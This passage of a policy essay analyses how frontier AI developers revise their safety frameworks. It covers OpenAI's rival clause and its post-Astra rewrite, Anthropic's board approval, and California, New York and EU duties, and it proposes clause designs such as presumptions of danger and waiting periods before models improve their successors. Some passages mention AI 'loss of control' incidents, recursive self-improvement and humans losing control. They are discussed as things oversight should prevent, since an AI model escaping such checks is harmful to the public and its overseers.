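Finally, making revision burdensome for the developer can give outsiders as much reason to trust a revision as a reviewer can. If the burden cuts the share of sound thresholds that the developer revises from 50% to 10%, outsiders see 30 warranted revisions and 7 unwarranted ones, so 81% are warranted. If it also deters the developer from making 6 of the warranted revisions, 77% are warranted and 6 outdated thresholds stay in force.

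These features reinforce one another only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose that 60% of warranted revisions and 20% of unwarranted ones meet the published criteria. If the reviewer's judgment is independent of the criteria, meeting them would raise the share of approved revisions that are warranted from 79% to 92%. If she only checked the criteria, her approval would add no further evidence.

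The table applies the five features to one clause and two processes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Feature | OpenAI's clause on rivals (2025) | OpenAI's rewrite (since August 2026) | Anthropic's process for amending its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria stated beforehand | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | A review at least once a year | The company can amend at any time |
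| Someone else's consent | Not required, though the board may reverse the decision | Not required, though the board may reverse the decision | The board approves, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Published reasons | An admission, and support for one claim | Given before the new text | A change log of uneven detail |
| Notice | None required | Months | New text appears before it takes effect, with no minimum interval |
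| Cost to the reviser | Safeguards must stay above the rival's | None from the process itself | None from the process itself |

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement in the announcement that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done so. It may then lower its safeguards in that area only if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to show that they are.

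There is a decent case for such a clause, because if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, strict filters on OpenAI's model protect hardly anyone and still get in the way of legitimate users. Filters can burden those users heavily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply reproduced by thezvi that biologists joke about how restrictive his company's biological filters are, and that competitors sometimes advertise their own more permissive ones.

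The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, though. Suppose a careless rival raises the yearly chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points, and each company that relaxes its safeguards in response adds another 0.2 points. Each company could honestly conclude that its own contribution was not meaningful, but ten of them would together add as much risk as the rival did.

The condition that OpenAI stay ahead of the rival sets a relative floor. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and the rival's rate 2, OpenAI may go down to 3. If the rival then drops to 1, OpenAI may go down to 2. The condition keeps OpenAI from having the worst safeguards in the industry, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from weakening its safeguards as the rival weakens its own. Anthropic's old escape clause had no such floor, but it required more action from the company, which would have had to put significant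 effort into persuading the US government to act.

The clause's trigger is also hard for outsiders to check. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned only a rival that "releases" a system, but the framework also covers a rival that develops one. Outsiders can examine a released model, but they may not know that an unreleased one exists. OpenAI may not know much more. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), it complained of making consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in that position could rarely confirm anything rigorously, so the clause should be hard to use honestly.

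OpenAI does not appear to have used its escape clause, and it may never need to. The framework also lists what OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers when it decides whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, including the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group can therefore allow for a careless rival when it interprets "sufficiently", without announcing it or keeping to a minimum level of protection. The limits on the escape clause do little good if this standard allows much the same adjustment without them.

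OpenAI's framework also says the group cannot "filibuster" a decision it dislikes. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation.

### The rewrite that followed Astra

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* dates the announcement of a rewrite to 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the old text.

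Missing the expected order was embarrassing for OpenAI, but it is good evidence that the company was not rewriting the framework to avoid the verdict. If it had been, it would have changed the threshold before assessing the model. The old threshold's wording had hardly changed since December 2023, yet it described Astra's capabilities well enough for OpenAI to reach a decision, so it seems to have remained usable even if other parts of the framework are out of date.

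Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that, around the time of the announcement, OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring, paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. These measures were expensive and cautious, so they make OpenAI's reasons for the rewrite more believable. But OpenAI took them under the old framework, and they do not guarantee that the new one will be as strict.

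Outsiders can't judge the rewrite properly until they can compare the texts. None of the posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November 2026 is a new Preparedness Framework. The yearly review doesn't help either, because outsiders get nothing to read if it makes no changes.

Outsiders may soon have better evidence about the safeguards themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside OpenAI, with access that can include source code, training data and unreleased models. None of them has a vote on the framework. But if their reports come out before the revised framework and describe how OpenAI's safeguards work in practice, readers will be able to see whether the revision requires more or less than OpenAI already does.

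### What a board's approval is worth

Anthropic's procedure comes closer than OpenAI's to requiring someone else's consent. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the right to appoint a majority of the directors. OpenAI's board can reverse a change, but the chief executive does not need its approval first. Requiring approval is better because the board has to look at each change, whereas a busy board may never act to reverse one.

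It is hard to tell from outside how demanding Anthropic's board is. The company has published eight versions of its policy since October 2024, but outsiders have no record of the board rejecting a proposal or sending one back. A board that passed 20% of unwarranted revisions might look the same to them as one that passed 90%. The lack of known rejections doesn't show that the board approves everything, because Anthropic's staff may drop proposals that they expect the directors to refuse. Similarly, the government in Lohmann's model never overrules the banker, because the banker takes care not to provoke it.

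Anthropic could easily settle this by publishing, with each new version, what the board or the Trust asked it to change. Even one or two examples would be informative, since a company would find it awkward to invent them. Anthropic could also set a minimum notice period. In version 2.2, it promised to publish the new text before a change took effect, but one day's notice would have been enough to keep that promise.

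### What the law requires when a framework changes

Before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, only a company's own procedure governed revisions to its framework. The law requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the company will revisit and update it, including any criteria that trigger an update. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

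New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its amended duties on revising a framework closely follow California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Companies sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and it binds only those that sign. A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months after it puts a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has undermined or will undermine the framework's adequacy. Any update must come with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

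| | How often the developer must review | What it must provide when it changes the framework | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | At least once a year | To the public: the modified framework and a justification, if the change is material | 30 days |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Follows California | Follows California | 30 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds for doubt | To the EU's AI Office: the unredacted update, with a changelog, version number and date | Five business days after the company confirms the update |

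European officials therefore see more than Californians do, and sooner, but the European public may see less. Signatories must publish only a summary of the framework, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. In California the public gets the document itself. The developer may redact it to protect things such as trade secrets or public safety, but must describe the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

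Neither regime requires developers to notify the public before a change takes effect. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. If SB 53 had applied then, the company could have published its justification as late as 13 June, 22 days after the release. It might also have argued that it did not have to publish one, because the duty covers only material modifications and Anthropic had called this one minor. "Material" is a standard, and the developer is the first to decide whether a change meets it.

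California's law does make it much less attractive for a developer to quietly ignore a commitment, which used to have no consequences unless somebody found out. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can avoid this legal risk by amending its framework in advance and explaining the change. If it keeps quiet and misses the commitment, it breaks the law. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a large developer's compliance with its framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

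### Why enforceable promises come out vague

The same duty to comply gives companies a reason to promise less, because the precise clauses that are useful to outsiders also make a breach easier to prove. If a framework commits a developer to testing every new model within 30 days, the attorney general needs only two dates to show a breach. If it commits the developer to testing "promptly", the state needs experts to argue about what was reasonable, and it may lose.

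The fine is too small to explain much caution by itself. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of their annual sales. Lawsuits also do damage by forcing companies to hand over internal documents and by making headlines. In November 2026, ITPro reports, California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Whichever laws the court applies, other companies' lawyers will have the case in mind when they draft the next framework.

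Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded to the new laws by writing a second document. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, a law it praised for "preserving flexibility" in how developers implement safety measures, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar role. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, and explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

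The 30-day duty applies to the framework that a developer publishes under the statute. If that framework is a separate compliance document, a company can drop a pledge from its voluntary policy without having to justify the change to the state. Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length, but seems to have done so by choice.

In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed the second document among his complaints about Anthropic. He called it a weaker alternative to the main policy, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments", meaning the use of models inside the company, and noted that Anthropic had been the first to create such a document. In a long reply, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other items on the list better. According to thezvi, he defended the compliance framework and the changes to the main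 policy as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when that was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

Flexibility is a good reason for having two documents. A company might sensibly publish a security goal that it has a 60% chance of meeting, but it would be foolish to turn that goal into a legal duty. If companies could be sued over every goal, they would drop their ambitious goals from their voluntary policies, and outsiders would know less about what they were trying to do.

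It is a much weaker answer to Calvin's complaint about what the binding document leaves out. SB 53 requires a framework to cover risk from the internal use of models, but a developer can probably comply by describing its approach in general terms. The omission is more worrying because the threshold that Anthropic told investors it had crossed concerns AI that speeds up the company's own research, which happens inside the company rather than among its customers.

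Legislators could weaken the incentive to be vague by setting some of the numbers in law. Amodei proposed something like this on 30 November. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. The gap makes sense in Kydland and Prescott's terms, because a long wait puts a developer at much less of a disadvantage if rivals have to wait too, and a company can't revise a statute when the wait becomes inconvenient. Amodei also argued that one company retreating from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

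The EU has asked companies for precision, with limited success. The Code calls for measurable risk tiers, but most of the thresholds that the Future of Life Institute compared in 2025 were qualitative. The Commission could not yet issue fines at the time, so this may change.

Courts could also give developers less reason to be vague. When an insurance policy is ambiguous, judges often read it in the customer's favour because the insurer chose the words. If a court treated safety frameworks the same way, it would take "promptly" to mean something close to the shortest reasonable time, and a developer would do better to state the number of days it needs. Some developers might respond by promising less overall, since SB 53 sets few minimum standards for what a framework must contain.

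A less burdensome remedy would be to reduce the penalty for a developer that reports its own breach. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late, when nobody could fine it for the delay. If a similar admission now cost it $1 million, its lawyers would probably advise it to stop committing to exact deadlines.

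## Clauses that combine a rule with a standard

A clause can fix part of its content in advance and leave the rest to whoever applies it. A lawyer who fears that a missed deadline will cost $1 million therefore has better options than replacing the deadline with "promptly". Companies and legislators already use several combinations of fixed and open terms. Most of them go wrong where the fixed part meets the open part, and a drafter who knows where that is can often repair the clause.

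### A number that starts a review

The simplest combination uses a numerical threshold to determine when a model must be examined and leaves what happens next to judgement. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, and the company then had to judge whether the model could "significantly help" a novice. Koessler and colleagues would also use compute as a first filter, and they would keep some judgement in the final decision by using risk estimates to inform it but never to settle it alone.

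Each stage can miss dangerous models. If 9 in 10 of them exceed the threshold, and reviewers recognise 8 in 10 of those they examine, the two stages together catch 72%. Even perfect reviewers could catch only 90%, because they would never see the rest. This is one more reason to set the threshold low.

A company can also stay under the fourfold threshold by taking small steps. If each new model uses twice the effective compute of the one before, no single step reaches the threshold, but the third new model uses eight times as much as the starting point. Anthropic's clause prevented this by measuring from the last model the company had fully tested, so the second new model would already have needed a full assessment.

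British nuclear regulation sets two numerical limits and leaves the risks between them to judgement. According to Koessler and colleagues, a plant's risk of killing a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. In between, the operator has to show that it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. A safety framework could treat test scores similarly, requiring nothing more below 40, safeguards above 80, and a reviewer's decision in between. This confines judgement to the doubtful cases. But once every new model scores above 80, reviewers have nothing left to decide, and the clause becomes an ordinary rule requiring safeguards for all of them.

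### Dangerous until shown otherwise

A presumption settles what a company must do when the evidence is unclear. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold counted as crossing it, so Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards without first establishing what the model could do. OpenAI used similar language in August 2026 when it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical. It tightened its controls without waiting for a firm answer.

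The value of a presumption depends on how many cases are doubtful. Suppose a developer tests 100 models and cannot classify 40 of them, 6 of which are dangerous. If it guards only the models it has shown to be dangerous, it releases those 6 without strict safeguards. If it presumes that every unclassified model is dangerous, it guards the 6 but also burdens the users of 34 harmless ones. The presumption is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model without strict safeguards does more than about 5.7 times as much harm as guarding a harmless one. For biological weapons, this condition seems easy to meet when guarding a model means adding classifiers. It is much harder to meet when guarding means halting development, because the developer would also halt 34 harmless models.

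"Rule out" is itself a standard unless the drafter says how much proof is enough. A company could promise to clear a model only if the 95% confidence interval for novices' success rate lies entirely below 20%. Suppose 10% of the novices in a trial succeed with the model's help. With 30 novices, the interval reaches about 27%, so the presumption stands. With 100, it reaches only about 18%, so the company may clear the model. A clause like this gives the company a reason to pay for the larger trial. If critics had to prove danger instead, the company would do better with a small trial or none.

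Presumptions become less useful as models approach the threshold. More results leave doubt about whether a model has crossed it, until the company presumes nearly every model dangerous and will then be tempted to ask for less proof. Much the same happened with Anthropic's lower AI research threshold.

It also matters who has to be convinced. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that wants to escape the presumption of systemic risk must convince the Commission, whereas Anthropic had to convince only itself. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further than either. It would require the developer to halt further development or deployment during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. A drafter would have to specify whose objections count, because rivals could halt each other's launches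 if anyone could object, and few objections would be raised if only the developer's own staff could object.

A presumption also lets a company leave the underlying question open indefinitely. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, outsiders learned that the company was being cautious but not what the model could do. Requiring an answer by a deadline, such as six months after release, would fix this.

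### A threshold that someone else may update

The EU AI Act sets a numerical threshold. Maldonado notes that Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the Act's thresholds by delegated act, which is quicker to adopt than a new statute. The article cites improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. The threshold in force is a public rule, but the decision to change it follows a standard, since the Commission is to act when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art.

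The article doesn't say whether the Commission should lower the number because algorithms improve or raise it because the leading models use more compute.

A regulator with the power to update a threshold may not use it, as the Commission's long delay shows. California requires an annual reassessment, and ARI would require the regulator to review its compute threshold on a fixed cycle and adjust it as compute becomes a less reliable proxy. Both approaches still depend on officials deciding to act.

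A drafter could instead make change the default. A statute might divide the threshold by three every year unless the regulator publishes a reason not to. A threshold of 10^25 operations, neglected for three years, would drop to about 3.7 × 10^23 and cover many unremarkable models. Their developers would complain, and the regulator would have to review the threshold. A threshold that rose by default could become too loose without anybody noticing, so a drafter who is unsure which direction to choose is safer making it fall.

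Whoever updates the requirements also needs to know enough to do it well. ARI proposes that the regulator collect evidence from developers, government scientists and independent researchers but write the requirements itself. This keeps the decision away from anyone with a stake in a launch, though the regulator would still face the kind of lobbying that France and Germany directed at the Commission.

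### A threshold that moves with the frontier

A drafter who doubts that officials will keep a number current can tie it to something that changes by itself. Maldonado notes that Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 2023 British definition of frontier AI referred to "today's most advanced models". The commitments that companies signed in Seoul a year later used the same definition without "today's", so the category now moves whenever the best models improve.

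A threshold set relative to the leading model avoids the problem that ever faster machines caused for the supercomputer controls, but it measures a model's rank, not how dangerous it is. Suppose a law covers every model within ten points of the leader on some index of capability. The leader scores 150, so a model that scores 142 is covered. A year later the leader scores 167, and a new model that scores 155 falls outside the law, although it is more capable than anything that existed the year before. That is the right result if legislators want to watch whoever is in front, but a serious failure if they want to catch models that could help someone build a weapon. In the second case, they need to add a floor so that any level of capability the law has once covered stays covered.

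A company can also move such a threshold by releasing a better model. When the leader goes from 150 to 167, its own earlier model drops out of the category along with everyone else's, even though millions of people may still be using it. Outsiders may be unable to tell where the threshold is, since the most advanced model is often unreleased.

A formula based on time avoids these problems, because anyone can apply it by checking the date. The rate in the formula can still be wrong. If a drafter divides a compute threshold by three each year but training methods improve sixfold each year, the threshold will be eight times too high after three years. Without any adjustment, it would be 216 times too high. Researchers already publish estimates of the rate, so outsiders can argue about it with evidence.

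### A fixed principle with a replaceable annex

Another way to keep a commitment current is to separate its purpose, which changes rarely, from the technical detail, which changes often. In ARI's blueprint, Congress would write five areas of risk into the statute, including offensive cyber capability and automated AI research. A regulator could add areas but not remove them. It would rewrite the minimum standards for developers' frameworks in each cycle, and could relax a technical requirement only if the public's margin of safety did not shrink. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would force legislators to reconsider the purpose as well.

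ARI would eventually let accredited private firms do some of the work of checking whether a developer has followed its published framework. Any competent examiner can apply this rule, because it requires a technical comparison with a fixed text. ARI would never delegate the decision about whether the framework is good enough, because applying that standard is a question of policy and needs someone with the authority to decide it.

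The promise that safety margins will not shrink is hard to apply. Suppose the old annex required filters that stop 95 of every 100 attacks. The new one allows filters that stop only 85, but adds monitoring that catches 12 of the remaining 15 within an hour. Three attacks now get past every safeguard instead of five, so the margin may have grown. But if an attacker can get what he needs in ten minutes, it has shrunk badly. The regulator has to decide whether the margin has shrunk, so this limit on its discretion depends on its own judgement.

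The rising floor may also discourage some developers from demonstrating stronger safeguards. ARI says that such a demonstration can prompt the government to require more in later cycles. A company that would find those safeguards expensive to run on every product has a reason not to disclose them. A market leader might choose to disclose them, because its rivals would have to catch up.

California's law is structured similarly, except that the developer writes its own annex and can replace it at any time. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is pessimistic about fixing this through better wording alone. He cannot see how to specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game, and he takes Anthropic's separate compliance framework as a sign that even a careful company will write one document for the law and another for itself.

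ARI would give senior officials an emergency power to halt a model that threatens imminent severe harm, to cover dangers that the annex has missed. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The test of imminent severe harm is a standard that officials could easily stretch, but the 72-hour limit is a rule that makes stretching it less useful. A fixed expiry date is a good way to contain a vague power, and a company could do the same by having every waiver of its own safeguards expire after a week unless the board renews it.

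### Dated goals that do not bind

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause and replaced a trigger that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls "binary" with more flexible responses. A board member wrote that the company was no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The replacement included the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals, many with dates. These goals can be quite definite but aren't binding, which reverses the usual combination.

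One of Anthropic's February goals was to develop a method of red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses, that would outdo the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The method would probably involve a good deal of automation. Anthropic later marked the goal complete and removed it from the roadmap in October 2026.

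An outsider with saved copies of the page could check that Anthropic set the goal, declared it met and removed it. To check whether the automated method outdid the bounty hunters, she would need to know what each had found on the same model with comparable effort. Even then, people could reasonably disagree about whether, say, four universal jailbreaks found by the hunters in a year contributed more than 40 narrow ones found by the automated method in a month. The goal looked like a rule because it included a comparison, but Anthropic had to use its own judgement to decide that it had been met.

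Removing a finished goal is normal, but it makes the goal look abandoned to anyone who reads only the current page, unless the company keeps a record of what it removed and why. A finished goal also doesn't require Anthropic to keep using the method, whereas its promise to keep classifiers at least as robust as the first ones lasts as long as the policy does. When a company meets a goal of this kind, it could make the result a minimum for the future.

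Over several years, outsiders could learn something from how many of its goals a company meets. If each goal has a 60% chance of success, a company will meet ten out of ten only about 0.6% of the time. A perfect record would suggest that the goals were easy or that the company graded itself generously. This method works only if the company keeps its missed goals public.

A date is also much less useful if the company publishes it only when changing it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary by a software developer, objects that nobody outside the company had seen the November date. It concedes that Anthropic's stock market filing in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement in the filing would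 carry legal risk. So the delay is probably real, but outsiders had no earlier promise to compare it with.

### Amodei's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei had suggested such limits in September without giving a number, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the new passage, which sets a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". During that period, a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer.

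Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding. He wants a principled line between them. The waiting period is a clever way to avoid drawing that line directly, because days are much easier to measure than autonomy.

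Once somebody has to apply the clause, though, it again falls on a spectrum between rule and standard. A model that debugs a data filter is helping to improve future models. If the law covers that, a company could not use its best programming model for two or three months on some of its most routine work. If the law doesn't, an official has to decide which kinds of help count, and the fixed time period doesn't settle that.

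| Part of the proposal | Rule or standard | What somebody must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | Rule, once the law picks a number | Nothing |
| Start of the wait | Neither yet | Which event ends the training of a model that keeps receiving updates |
| "Significantly greater capabilities" | Standard | Greater than which model, and on what measure |
| Use to enhance future models | Standard | Which kinds of help count |
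| Exemption for safety work | Standard | Which research is for safety |
| Longer wait | Standard, in one direction only | When an extension is justified |

The proposal therefore combines a rule about how long developers must wait with standards about which models and uses are covered. Unlike a motorist who sees a 65 sign, a developer reading this clause would know the length of the wait before it knew whether the wait applied to it. Most avoidance would involve the standards. A company could release a series of models, each only a little better than the last, so the law needs to compare each one with the last model that served its wait. It could also use an unfinished version of a model before training officially ends, or describe capability research as safety research, sometimes sincerely. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Schuett and colleagues cite as a safety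 practice, also made chatbots much more useful.

Amodei's name for the proposal is also slightly misleading, since a wait does not cap how large the next improvement may be. If a company normally takes 120 days to go from one generation of models to the next and could do nothing useful during the wait, a 60-day wait would slow it by a third and a 90-day wait by 43%. In practice, its researchers would keep working with the previous model, so the effect would be smaller. The slowdown would also shrink if each generation brought a larger improvement.

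Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which by the same calculation would slow the company by about 10% at most. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the company to stop unilaterally, multiplies the 14 days by the six generations he assumes remain before humans lose control, and gets less than three extra months. On his assumptions, the legal wait would add 12 to 18 months. That is a strong argument for the law over the voluntary version, though Häggström would find neither enough. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the company presents its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so for now the 14 days resemble a goal on the roadmap.

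Even compliance during the 14 days is hard to check. Anthropic promises not to apply a new model to research "aimed at" improving later ones, so compliance depends on what its researchers intend. Tech Trenches complains that the essay doesn't say anyone will log which jobs used the model or publish the log. METR and other evaluators inside the company could check, but Mowshowitz thinks the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

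A rule about access would be easier to verify than one about purpose. Anthropic could block all internal accounts except those of named safety teams from using a new model for 14 days, and let an evaluator read the access records. The safety teams might still do some capability work, and some harmless work would have to wait, but the evaluator could tell in an afternoon whether the company had kept its promise.

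Two parts of the proposal are well designed. Judging by the passage, the agency could lengthen the wait but not shorten it, so it could not use its discretion to give companies the shorter wait they will push for. Amodei also wants federal law to be a floor, so that states could demand more. His fifth principle is much less definite. According to Diario TI, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds beyond which developers could not train or deploy models without matching gains in safety, but the essay gives no values for those thresholds.

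Critics who want something firmer face the same difficulty. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Written as a clause, this would be a standard with a very severe consequence, even though a ban sounds like a rule. Somebody would have to judge which systems humans cannot control, preferably before they are built.

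### Two clauses rewritten

OpenAI's promise not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk is a good candidate for tightening. A company could write this for biology instead:

> We will not deploy a model that has reached High until two outside teams have each spent 200 hours attacking its safeguards. If either team finds a method that gets answers to more than half of our restricted questions, we will repair the safeguards and repeat the test. If neither does, our safety group must still explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable. We will treat the safeguards as insufficient until all of this is complete. On the day of release we will publish both teams' findings and any dissent within the group.

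The draft keeps a standard, because "acceptable" still means what the safety group decides, but the group can no longer decide until certain things have happened, and unfinished tests count against the launch. An outsider could check the hours, the findings and the date without knowing whether the group was right. The company's lawyers would worry that a breach would be easy to prove, but most of the exact promises concern things the company controls, such as how long it pays people to test, and none of them sets an exact level of safety.

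One weakness of the clause is that the company chooses the teams, and a team that hopes for another contract may not try as hard as an attacker would. Two hundred hours may also become a weak requirement if automated tools can do the same work in an afternoon, so the figure belongs in an annex with a review date.

xAI's limit of fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions has the opposite problem. The number is clear, but it has no stated purpose. The limit could become:

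> This limit exists to stop people with basic scientific training from getting help with a chemical or biological weapon. We will not release a model that answers 1 in 20 or more of our restricted questions. If a model answers fewer, an outside reviewer will read the answers it gave. We will not release the model if the reviewer finds that those answers would help such a person noticeably more than the answers of the first model we tested under this clause. Every six months the reviewer will replace a quarter of the questions, and we will publish the latest model's score on both the old set and the new one.

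The number is still a ceiling that a lenient reviewer cannot raise. The reviewer checks whether a later model's few answers are far more useful, which the number does not measure. They compare each model with the first one because comparing it with its predecessor would let helpfulness creep upwards. If they overlooked a 10% increase at every release, after ten releases the model would be 2.6 times as helpful as the first. Outsiders could not see the new questions, but they could tell from the two published scores whether those questions had made the test easier.

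Two reviewers might still apply "noticeably" differently. To replace the word, a drafter would need a measure of helpfulness that would probably be out of date within a year or two.

### How the combinations compare

The scores run from 1 (poor) to 3 (good) in every column, so a 3 for abuse means that a clause is hard to abuse. "Revision" refers to how visible changes to the commitment are. The scores are rough judgements of the clauses without the repairs suggested above.

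| Combination | Ageing | Outside checking | Revision | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number that starts a review | 3: if it starts low, age mostly brings needless reviews | 2: outsiders can confirm that a review took place, but not that it was sound | 2: the number changes by amendment, the review by reinterpretation | 2: the company can go easy on the models it reviews |
| Presumption of danger | 2: it survives new models but ends up covering nearly all of them | 3: outsiders need only know that the company has not cleared the model | 1: the company can quietly ask for less proof | 2: doubt counts against the company, but it judges its own proof |
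| Threshold that someone else updates | 2: it lasts only if the updater acts | 3: the current number is public | 3: each change is a published amendment | 2: companies can lobby for a looser number or for delay |
| Threshold tied to the frontier | 2: it keeps pace with models but loses touch with danger | 1: the best model may be a secret | 2: the line moves without an amendment, though by a published method | 2: a leader's new model can free its older ones |
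| Principle with an annex | 3: drafters can replace the detail alone | 2: checkers can compare conduct with the annex, but adequacy takes judgement | 2: changes are visible, but their effect on safety is hard to compare | 2: safer if a regulator writes the annex, and much less safe if the company does |
| Dated goal that does not bind | 2: it expires on its own date | 2: the date is easy to check, the achievement often isn't | 1: a goal can disappear from the page | 1: missing it has no set consequence |
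| Waiting period before AI improves AI | 2: the days stay clear, but may become too short | 1: outsiders need records of how staff used the model | 2: the length changes by amendment, the scope by reinterpretation | 1: a company can relabel capability work as safety work |
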